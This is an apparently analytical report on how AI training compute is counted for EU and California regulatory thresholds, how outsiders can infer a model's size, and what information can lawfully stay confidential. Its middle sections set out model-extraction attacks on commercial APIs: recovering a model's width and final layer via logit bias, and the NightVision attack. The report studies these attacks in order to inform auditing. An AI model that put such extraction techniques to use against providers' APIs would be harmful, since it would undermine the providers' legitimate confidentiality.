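For the hardware method, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, which is 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025) gives the H100's peak speed in the 16-bit format Meta used as 989 trillion operations per second. At that speed the chips would have performed 1.10 × 10^26 operations, so a total of 3.8 × 10^25 implies a utilisation of about 35%.

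Meta reported a somewhat higher speed for the main part of pre-training, about 400 trillion operations per second on each of 16,384 chips, or 40% of the peak. Applying 40% to all logged hours gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 16% more than the architecture method. The chips were probably slower for some of that time, for instance during restarts after hardware failures.

Small mistakes in the inputs cause much larger gaps. The model card also lists 39.3 million hours for all three sizes of Llama 3.1 combined, and using that total would lower the derived utilisation to 27%. A provider that took the H100's 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second from the data sheet and kept 40% utilisation would report 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, twice as much. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its examples, which would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

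The two methods can agree even when both are wrong. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens the cluster processes per second by 6 · P, then dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. If a provider puts this utilisation into the hardware formula, the number of chips and the peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 · P · D. An error in P would then affect both estimates equally. Counters on the chips can measure utilisation independently, but they also record work that the Commission leaves out.

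Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because it reveals less about the model. An official can check chip hours without seeing the design, but cannot recalculate the utilisation without P. Llama's chip hours would give 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 25% utilisation and 5.5 × 10^25 at 50%.

Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They wanted regulators to use the geometric mean of the two figures, which is the square root of their product. The Commission did not adopt this and asks for only one estimate.

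### Mixture-of-experts models

In the guidelines, P stands for the total number of parameters, because the short formula is meant for dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model, P must count only the parameters used on each token. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them per token. Using the total for P would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 18.

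DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct calculation, which counts only the parameters used for each token, gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Counting all the parameters would wrongly give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is six times the threshold and more than the compute used to train Llama 3.1. The EU's documentation form asks only for total parameters, so an official using it to check a mixture-of-experts model could easily make this mistake.

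The hardware method avoids the problem as long as the provider measures utilisation with chip counters. If the provider calculates utilisation from tokens per second, it again needs the number of active parameters.

### What goes into the total

The Commission defines training compute narrowly for ordinary general-purpose models, counting only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it uses a broader definition, under which providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of compute to include and exclude, and the Commission may change the list of exclusions as techniques develop.

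| Computation | Counts toward 10^25? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Anything that directly contributes to parameter updates |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | Includes samples the developer discards |
| Training weights that the developer later merges, averages or builds on | Yes | Includes weights used as a starting point |
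| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Hard to tell apart from other public data |
| Training the parent models used in distillation | No | Even if the parent is the same model |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | Even if the auxiliary model is the same model |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They only diagnose the model |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through what people learn |
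| Recomputing activations | No | A way to save memory |

Generating synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote, can account for a large part of the total compute. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, since there is no backward pass. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters therefore takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The Commission counts all of this, even if the developer keeps only one token in ten, because the Act's recitals name synthetic data generation as part of training compute. Read literally, the Commission's exemption for public data would let a developer lower its total by publishing the data set. Erben and colleagues would exclude synthetic data generation, because the data can be used to train any model and an auditor can't easily tell who generated it.

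Merged weights are another point of disagreement. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission's rule adds the ten figures together, so the new model starts at 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten because they argue that combining models adds little capability, though they concede that a developer could hide compute this way.

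Much of the trouble with chip counters comes from recomputed activations. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which training software normally stores for use in the backward pass. To save memory, the software can discard them and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, so a provider that relied on the counters would overstate its total by a third unless it subtracted the extra work.

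### Precision and the margin of error

Chips can store numbers in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Halving the number of bits reduces precision but typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues support this because models trained at different precisions with the same number of operations are almost equally capable. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore reach a threshold in about half the chip time.

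Some experimental designs replace most multiplications with additions. For one of them, BitNet, Erben and colleagues suggest lowering the factor of six in the formula to as little as 0.16. They derive that number from the energy the operations use, so it does not fit well with a rule that counts an addition the same as any other operation.

The 30% margin exists mainly because providers often have to estimate compute before training ends. For Llama 3.1, a reported figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would be within the margin if the true value were between about 2.7 × 10^25 and 4.9 × 10^25. The results of the simple formula, the detailed calculation and the hardware estimate at 40% utilisation all fall in that range. But two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a provider that reports the lower result could be outside the margin if the higher one is correct.

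A provider whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP can't subtract the 30% margin and treat the model as below the threshold.

### A model just below 10^25

The counting rules could determine whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek's largest 2026 model, reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 1.6 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 49 billion per token, and 33 trillion tokens of pre-training. By the formula, pre-training took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3% below the threshold. Even if both inputs were at the top of their rounding ranges, the result would be 9.95 × 10^24. Counting the compute used by attention could close the gap by itself, although DeepSeek designed the model's attention to use unusually little.

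Post-training adds more compute. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them as teachers for the final model. The final model generated its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that the specialists assigned to each possible next token. This is a form of distillation, so the specialists are parent models and the compute used to train them doesn't count.

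DeepSeek does not state how much compute post-training took. Suppose training the specialists took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the distillation took 2 × 10^23. DeepSeek would add only the distillation and get a total of 9.9 × 10^24, below the threshold. If it had merged the specialists by averaging their weights, their training would count and the total would be 1.1 × 10^25. Only the merged model would be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though the pre-training and the specialists would be the same in both cases.

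The exclusion is partly justified because a teacher may have served many students, and a developer that distils from another company's model usually can't know how much compute was used to train it. Neither reason applies when a company trains the specialists itself to produce one final model. In that case, the exclusion departs from the Commission's general rule that compute contributing to capabilities should count.

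Erben and colleagues proposed that providers should not have to track minor techniques in detail if these together took less than 20% of the total compute. This simplification would make close cases harder to judge. It would be harmless for Llama 3.1, which used almost four times the threshold, but an untracked 3% could determine whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro crosses it.

### Fine-tuning after release

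Under both SB 53 and the EU guidelines, any further training a developer does on a model after release counts toward the total. In California, a developer that released a model trained with 9.8 × 10^25 operations and later used 3 × 10^24 more for reinforcement learning would have a frontier model, because the total would pass 10^26.

Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that makes a small modification to another company's model does not become a provider, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule. SB 53's total includes the compute of the original run, so a start-up that lightly fine-tuned an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would end up with a model above the threshold. It is unclear whether the start-up would then count as having trained a frontier model.

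Unlike the EU's rules, SB 53 also does not specify how to treat synthetic data, distillation or merged weights, and it sets no margin of error. It counts integer operations, whereas the EU's threshold refers only to floating-point ones. A developer could therefore reach different totals for the same model under EU and California rules, and a developer proving its compute would have to state which rules it followed.

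### Why reinforcement learning is harder to count

Pre-training uses text that already exists, so the developer can estimate the compute from the length of the text multiplied by the size of the model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material, which can take more computation than learning from it.

Erben and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, as an extreme case. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on the resulting move took about 10^11 FLOP, so counting only the training updates would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues count the search too, because the positions it produced were useful mainly to that version of the program at that moment.

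The imbalance is usually smaller for language models. Suppose a model generates 64 answers to a problem and the developer trains it on eight of them, all of the same length. Generation takes two operations per parameter per token and training takes six, so generating the 64 answers takes 128 units of compute and training on the eight takes 48. A provider that entered only the training tokens in 6 · P · D would report 48 of the 176 units, or about a quarter. The Commission's rule on discarded samples suggests that all 64 answers count.

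The other case study, Tülu 405B, shows that post-training can also take very little compute. The Allen Institute for AI built this model on Llama 3.1 405B, using direct preference optimisation. Several models, including Tülu, answered a set of prompts, and another model graded the answers. The developers then paired better answers with worse ones and trained Tülu to favour the better ones. Training also required the probabilities that an earlier, fixed copy of the model gave to each answer. Training took six operations per parameter per token and the fixed copy took two, so the total for 150 million tokens was 8 × 405 billion × 150 million, or about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

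Erben and colleagues do not count the compute used to write and grade the answers, because other developers could reuse them. The Commission's rule would count the compute for writing any answers that the developer did not publish. A developer that obtained answers from another company's model over the internet would have to guess how much compute they took, since it knows neither the model's size nor the chips it ran on.

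Reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning, create a different problem. The Commission excludes the compute for training them, even where the reward model and the trained model are the same. In DeepSeek-V4's post-training, the model grades its own answers, and DeepSeek trains it to grade better. That training changes the model's own parameters, so it counts under the Commission's general rule. DeepSeek can avoid deciding which rule applies because this happens while it trains the specialists, whose compute is excluded anyway. For a developer that used the same technique without distillation, the two rules would conflict.

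The hardware method doesn't solve these problems. DeepSeek generates answers with 4-bit weights but trains in 8-bit format, so the calculation may need a different peak speed for each stage. Its scheduler can interrupt any job to make room for another. When two jobs share a chip, current tools can't measure each job's utilisation separately. DeepSeek also trains its models in hundreds of thousands of small simulated computers, where they run code and use software tools, and the guidelines don't specify whether those computers' operations count.

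Better record-keeping would help with part of this. DeepSeek already logs every generated token as the model produces it, so that an interrupted job can resume where it stopped. A developer that kept such logs could count the generated tokens, including those in discarded answers, and multiply the count by twice the number of active parameters to estimate the operations used to generate them.

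## Working out what outsiders can already infer

How much an audit needs to conceal depends on what competitors can already find out. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so the architecture is public. Closed models run only on servers that the developer or its partners control, but outsiders can estimate some features of their architecture, with mixed success. Training compute is harder to infer in both cases, because it also depends on how much text the model was trained on.

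### What an open-weight model's files contain

An open-weight release normally consists of a small configuration file, which lists the settings that software needs to rebuild the model, and much larger files that hold the weights. For Llama 3.1 405B, the settings include 126 layers, a width of 16,384, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a 16-bit number format, which takes two bytes per parameter. The configuration file of a mixture-of-experts model also gives the number of experts. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 send each token to eight of 256 experts, and to one additional expert that processes every token.

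The weight files of an open-weight model such as Llama usually begin with an index of the name, format and dimensions of every table of numbers. Anyone with these files alone could work out the number of layers and the width, so an audit that hid Llama's architecture from a regulator would protect nothing. The files don't record the training data, the number of training tokens or the chip hours, so the developer can still keep those private.

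### Estimating the width from two numbers

Suppose an outsider has neither file but learns how many layers a model has and how much disk space its weights occupy. A proof protocol could expose both numbers. If the model is a conventional dense one, the outsider can estimate its width from these two numbers.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the weights of Llama 3.1 405B at about 810 GB. At two bytes per parameter, that makes 405 billion parameters.

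The next step uses the standard design of a layer. The attention part has four square tables of d × d numbers, where d is the width, so it has 4d² parameters. The feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, expands the token's list of d numbers to 4d and then shrinks it back to d. The two tables for this have 4d² parameters each. A layer therefore has about 12d² parameters, and a model with L layers has

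P ≈ 12 · L · d²

With 405 billion parameters and 126 layers, the estimated width d is the square root of 405 billion / 1,512, or about 16,370. That is about 0.1% below the true width of 16,384. Rounding the estimate to the nearest multiple of 128 gives exactly 16,384. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rounds its width estimates this way because developers almost always choose multiples of powers of two.

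This precision is partly luck, because two errors in the rule almost cancel out for Llama 3.1 405B. The rule assumes 12d² parameters per layer, slightly more than the 11.875d² given by a fuller formula from Ellis and colleagues, which accounts for the three feed-forward tables of Llama-style models and their use of attention with fewer parameters. The rule also leaves out the tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back, which have about 4.2 billion parameters. In the smaller Llama 3.1 models, each layer has more than 12d² parameters, so both errors push the estimate up.

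| Model | Layers | Parameters | Width from the rule | True width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 405 billion | 16,370 | 16,384 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 70.6 billion | 8,570 | 8,192 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 8.0 billion | 4,570 | 4,096 |
| Gemma 7B | 28 | 8.5 billion | 5,040 | 3,072 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 671 billion | 30,280 | 7,168 |
| Kimi K2 | 61 | about 1 trillion | about 37,000 | 7,168 |

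### Where the calculation fails

The rule overestimates the width of Google's Gemma 7B by 64%, even though the model is dense, because its layers have an unusual shape. The feed-forward part of each layer expands each token's list to eight times the model's width and uses three tables instead of two, so a layer has about 29d² parameters.

The errors are much larger for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 have the same number of layers and the same width, but Kimi K2 has 384 experts per layer while DeepSeek-V3 has 256. The extra experts take up disk space without making the model wider. Using only the parameters active on each token works better. DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters give a width of 7,110, which is within 1% of the true width, and Kimi K2's 32 billion give 6,610, which is 8% too low. But an outsider can't work out the number of active parameters from the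 file size.

The estimate also depends on the number format. If the outsider assumed the 810 GB held 8-bit numbers, the calculation would give 810 billion parameters and a width of about 23,150. Assuming 4-bit numbers would give 1.62 trillion parameters and a width of about 32,730. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters in roughly 65 GB because it stores most of them in just over four bits each. Someone who assumed two bytes per parameter would estimate 33 billion.

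A model's training compute can't be worked out from its width and parameter count alone, even if both are correct, because it also depends on the number of training tokens. Training a model of Llama's size on 2 trillion tokens would have taken 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens and went far above the threshold, but the weight files would be the same size in both cases.

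### Reading the width from a model's outputs

Customers usually use a closed model through an API, an interface that takes prompts and returns text. Some APIs also return the probability the model gave to each token it chose, or to several likely alternatives. Researchers can estimate the model's width from these probabilities.

In its last step, a language model converts a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width, into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens. Because all the scores depend on the same d numbers, an outsider can work out d from the scores alone. Similarly, if three sliders control a hundred lamps in a theatre, every scene is a mixture of the same three patterns of light, and someone with enough photographs could count the sliders without seeing the control desk. To find a model's width, a researcher collects the scores for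 more than d prompts and uses linear algebra to count the independent patterns.

Two groups, led by Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson, demonstrated this on commercial APIs in 2024. They used a feature called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the score of any token. Suppose the most likely next token has a probability of 40%, and the API doesn't show the probability of a less likely one. Lowering the less likely token's score by 1 makes the top token slightly more probable. If the top token's probability rises to 42.7%, the hidden probability must have been 10%. Repeating this for every token and thousands of prompts gives the full set of scores. Carlini's group also recovered the model's final layer, apart from an unknown rotation.

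Major providers then removed or restricted logit bias, and many also limited the probabilities they return. But *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still show values for the 20 most likely tokens.

Later work has extended the technique. The algorithm in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) finds the width from complete lists of log-probabilities, then solves for the rest of the output layer. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found that the final layer can be recovered approximately without the probabilities, using only the order in which a model ranks its possible next tokens. A provider can prevent this recovery by showing only a short list of top tokens, but a list of suitable length would still identify the model. A regulator could therefore,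 in principle, check which model a company was serving without learning its parameters.

Ellis and colleagues designed an attack called NightVision for APIs that return only the probability of the one token the model generated. They send prompts that mix scripts and symbols in combinations the model has probably never seen, so that it spreads its predictions over many tokens. They sample each prompt up to a million times and keep only the tokens that appear for every prompt they retain. This gives them a smaller but complete table of probabilities, which they use to estimate the model's width.

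In a test on 32 open models whose true widths were known, the attack's width estimates were off by 23% on average. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve, but for some dense models it was off by 49% to 64%. The attack typically needs around 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters and none was wider than 4,096, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a frontier model.

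### Estimating size from response times

NightVision uses response times to estimate the number of layers. A model has to process the whole prompt before it answers. For very long prompts, most of the processing time goes on attention, and this time grows roughly with the number of layers, the width and the square of the prompt's length. Ellis and colleagues measured this relationship on open models, then solved for the number of layers in the target model. They calculated the number of parameters from the layers and the width.

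Even with the correct width, Ellis and colleagues' estimates of layer and parameter counts were off by about 50% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. For smaller models, the errors often exceeded 100%. The errors were only 16% and 14% for one 7-billion-parameter model in the Qwen family. Ellis and colleagues had not tested the timing method across varied serving environments, and a commercial provider can change its chips or software without telling customers.

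Epoch AI has estimated the size of closed models from their speed and price. A larger model is normally slower or more expensive to run, because the chips have to read its active parameters from memory to generate text. But speed and price also depend on the chips, the number format, and how many customers' requests the provider processes together. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of this approach at a factor of two or more.

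### Estimating size from what a model knows

Li's own method tests how many obscure facts a model has memorised. Improvements in training can help a smaller model reason better, but it still has to store facts it can't derive, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. Earlier research suggests that models store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Li compared the scores of 93 open models with their known sizes and found that a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points. When Li predicted each model's size from the other 92, half the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of three.

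For closed models, Li gives estimates with ranges that should contain the true size 90% of the time. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters (range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion (range 1.1 to 11.2 trillion). Fable's accuracy was only 2.1 percentage points lower than GPT-5.5's, so small changes in accuracy change the size estimate a lot. Estimates above a trillion are especially weak because Li had only two open models of that size for comparison.

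The method also becomes unreliable when a model declines to answer. Li's estimates for Claude Opus are 892 billion parameters for version 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. The later versions refused to answer more often, which lowered their scores, and Li doesn't believe that the models shrank. For one open model with 70 billion parameters, the method estimated 490 billion.

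*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a deliberately cautious lower limit on a model's size by giving the model fragments of well-known texts and checking whether it predicts the next token correctly. The results suggest that some developers have greatly enlarged their models from one generation to the next, while others have kept theirs under a fairly strict size ceiling.

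The number of facts a mixture-of-experts model can recall is a poor guide to its training compute. Training compute depends on the number of parameters active on each token, but Li found that the number of facts follows the total number of parameters more closely, presumably because all the experts store facts.

### Estimating compute from chips, power and spending

Outsiders can also approach training compute by estimating how much computing power the developer has. Epoch AI tracks this by converting each company's chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on how many 8-bit operations per second each chip can perform. Much of the uncertainty is about which chips to count, since cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, one decision about whose compute to include may change the estimates by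 around 10% to 25%.

That is more accurate than the other methods, but it measures the whole company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. A company with a million of them, running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about 35 hours. It could therefore have trained a model far above that threshold, trained many models below it, or used most of the chips to serve customers.

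A power supply gives a similar upper limit for a single site. A data centre with 100 megawatts can run about 70,000 H100s if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. In three months of 16-bit training at 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 2 × 10^26 operations. An observer who knew the site's power supply could rule out a run of 10^27 operations there in that time, but could not tell whether the developer had trained one large model or several small ones.

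Spending figures have the same weakness. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, less than 1% of the quarter's spending, so even a tenfold error in an estimate of the run's compute would be hard to detect from the total.

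### Anthropic's December statement

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. The company said those estimates are typically too high. Kaplan wrote that many of the models took considerably less, and according to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes post-training.

Vladimir Nesov had published one of those estimates, putting the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He multiplied 6 by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. After the announcement, he suggested in a comment on backslashN's post changing these to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. The same formula gives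 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the original estimate.

Nesov had based his estimate partly on Anthropic's prices and its probable profit margin. A smaller model should be cheaper to run, so to explain the same prices he now had to assume that Anthropic's chips ran at about 40% utilisation instead of 60% to 70%. An outsider who knows only the price can't distinguish a large model that runs efficiently from a smaller one that runs less efficiently. The outsider must guess the number of training tokens separately. Nesov's revision cut the active parameters by less than a third and halved the tokens per parameter, which together reduced the compute by a factor of four.

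Estimates based on a model's abilities are likely to be too high because newer algorithms need less compute to reach the same performance. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an estimate based on how much compute last year's models needed for the same performance will be about six times too high.

Anthropic had corrected an outside estimate before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) published a correction to an article about Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Anthropic told the article's author that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, a cost of $20 million to $50 million would mean roughly 3 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. This crude estimate puts the model above the EU's threshold and below California's.

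The 2026 statement is less useful for any single model, because outsiders have to guess which models it covers. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably fall below 10^26 FLOP, and Mythos and Fable may not. A ceiling of 10^26 also doesn't help a European regulator much, since a model below it could still have used nine times the EU's threshold. The statement shows that informed outsiders can be wrong by more than the 30% that the European Commission allows providers. A regulator could use outsiders' estimates to decide which companies to question, but not to check a reported figure.

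### What developers disclose voluntarily

Developers of closed models have rarely published details of their training. Erben and colleagues noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* that, among the companies with recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish more, though mostly not compute figures. OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in previous years. More compute could explain this, but so could better algorithms or better data. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so other companies' results are not directly comparable.

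*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledging that the data gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, in the same article as the statement about compute.

Loss figures can also give outsiders clues about how a company builds its models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. That pattern would fit Anthropic pre-training one model and improving it through successive rounds of post-training. If so, a competitor could conclude that most of the improvement came from post-training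 without seeing the architecture.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates its compute, how much of its research is done by AI systems, and how well it oversees them. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators might be able to check a compute figure directly, but they would see the records that a private proof would keep hidden.

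## Deciding what can lawfully stay secret

A developer that wants to keep its architecture private can show the regulator its records and rely on the law to stop officials from passing them on, so it may not need cryptography. Medicines regulators and financial supervisors have worked this way for decades, and the EU, California and New York all have some confidentiality rules for AI. These rules protect a developer only if the information qualifies and someone can enforce the duty to keep it confidential.

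### The tests for a trade secret

The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive sets three tests for a trade secret. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't easily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The company must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A combination of well-known parts can qualify, so a company could protect an unusual arrangement of standard layers.

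The US Defend Trade Secrets Act has nearly the same tests. The information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily work it out by proper means. California's definition leaves out the second condition, so a defendant has to argue as a defence that the information could readily be worked out by proper means.

In both the EU and the US, competitors may study a product that is on the market, although a contract can forbid it. If they can readily work something out that way, it is hard to claim as a trade secret. An attack as costly and imprecise as NightVision probably doesn't make the true width readily available. Courts decide such claims on each company's facts, but these are the likely results for a closed model:

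| Information | What outsiders can work out | Likely strength of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | A rough estimate, sometimes wrong by a factor of four or more | Moderate for the exact figure, weak for a broad range |
| Parameter count | Usually within a factor of three | Moderate for the exact figure, weak for a broad range |
| Layer count | A rough estimate, often wrong by about 50% | Moderate, stronger in combination with other details |
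| Detailed architecture | The width in some cases, little else | Strong where the design differs from published ones |
| Data mixture | Broad categories, not proportions | Strong for the proportions, weak for the categories |
| Training recipe | Very little | Strong, unless the company has published it |

The compute total is the least certain case. It doesn't tell a competitor how to build anything, but it has some commercial value. A competitor that used 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a similar model would learn from a figure of 5 × 10^25 that better methods could save three quarters of its compute. The layer count alone is probably worth less, though it is worth more to someone who also knows the storage footprint and can estimate the width.

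Trade secrecy does not by itself entitle a company to withhold information from a regulator. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place any law that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities in the public interest. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, treat trade secrecy as a conditional limit on transparency and discuss *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check, and the company that ran the check cited trade secrecy when the customer asked for an explanation. The court held that the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would then decide what the customer could see. Under the same approach, an AI developer that wanted to keep its architecture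 secret from everyone else would have to disclose it to an authority.

### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, so it might still cover a compute total that failed the trade secret tests. It makes an exception for certain disclosures that the Trade Secrets Directive allows, such as a whistleblower exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. The EU treaties also require officials to maintain professional secrecy, even after they leave their posts.

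Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. To check a dense model's compute total, the AI Office could easily justify asking for the number of training tokens and the chip logs. For a mixture-of-experts model, it would also need the number of active parameters, which the documentation form leaves out. The office would struggle to justify asking for the code that cleaned the training data.

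The AI Office's power to conduct its own model evaluations is also limited. It can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the answers to its requests are insufficient, but it can also evaluate one to investigate systemic risks.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) objects that under this arrangement regulators must meet a standard of strict necessity that the Act does not define, while companies can often obstruct access just by asserting confidentiality. That seems overstated for general-purpose models, because the Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete answer. But a dispute over what is strictly necessary could cause long delays. The standard also gives developers an argument for cryptographic proofs, because officials would find it harder to justify asking for the layer count if a proof had already settled whether a model exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

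In 2026 the European Union's Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as with many chatbots. During an inspection, officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its offices. The right of entry would not cover a data centre in Texas, for example. Officials may use what they collect under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act.

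Article 78 also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where necessary, if they have an agreement with those regulators guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. They do not need the developer's consent. A company that trusted the AI Office with its records might have less trust in a foreign regulator that receives them.

### What document requests could expose

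Any EU citizen or resident can ask the Commission for documents it holds, including those it received from companies. Under Regulation 1049/2001, the Commission must refuse if releasing a document would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission releases the rest. It normally consults the company first, but the company has no veto and would have to go to court to stop the release.

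The drug company PTC Therapeutics tested these rules when it tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical study report. It lost in the Court of Justice in 2020. The court held that the agency did not have to presume the whole report was confidential, and that the company had to explain specifically how releasing particular passages would harm it.

An AI developer could probably give such an explanation for its training recipe or architectural details, but would find it harder to give one for a compute figure rounded to a power of ten, or for the date it notified the Commission. Some of this becomes public anyway, because the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A model's presence on the list suggests that its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, unless the Commission designated it for other reasons.

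### Redactions in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows developers to redact the documents they must publish, such as transparency reports and safety frameworks. They may remove what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe in the published version what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

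Developers don't need the state's approval to redact. If the state attorney general later challenged a redaction as unnecessary, the retained copy would be the obvious evidence. The rule rarely matters for compute and architecture, because the published documents don't have to include either.

SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts to stop employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting violations of the act to the attorney general, provided the employees have reasonable cause. If such an employee learned that a released model had passed 10^26 operations and that the company had published no transparency report for it, the employee could tell the attorney general despite a confidentiality agreement.

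New York's law has almost the same redaction rule, but the two states treat confidential filings differently. In California, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports on the internal use of models. New York's wording is looser and requires staff to be authorised to know the information. California officials must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before they pass incident reports to other parts of government, while New York lets DIGIT decide whether to consider it. But New York specifies that reports stay exempt from its public-records law after DIGIT passes them on.

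Neither state's public-records exemption mentions compute figures. Both cover incident reports and assessments of risks from internal use, and California's also covers reports from employees. If DIGIT used its rulemaking power to ask for a compute total, a developer would have to rely on New York's general exemption for records whose release would substantially harm a company's competitive position. An explicit exemption would require new legislation.

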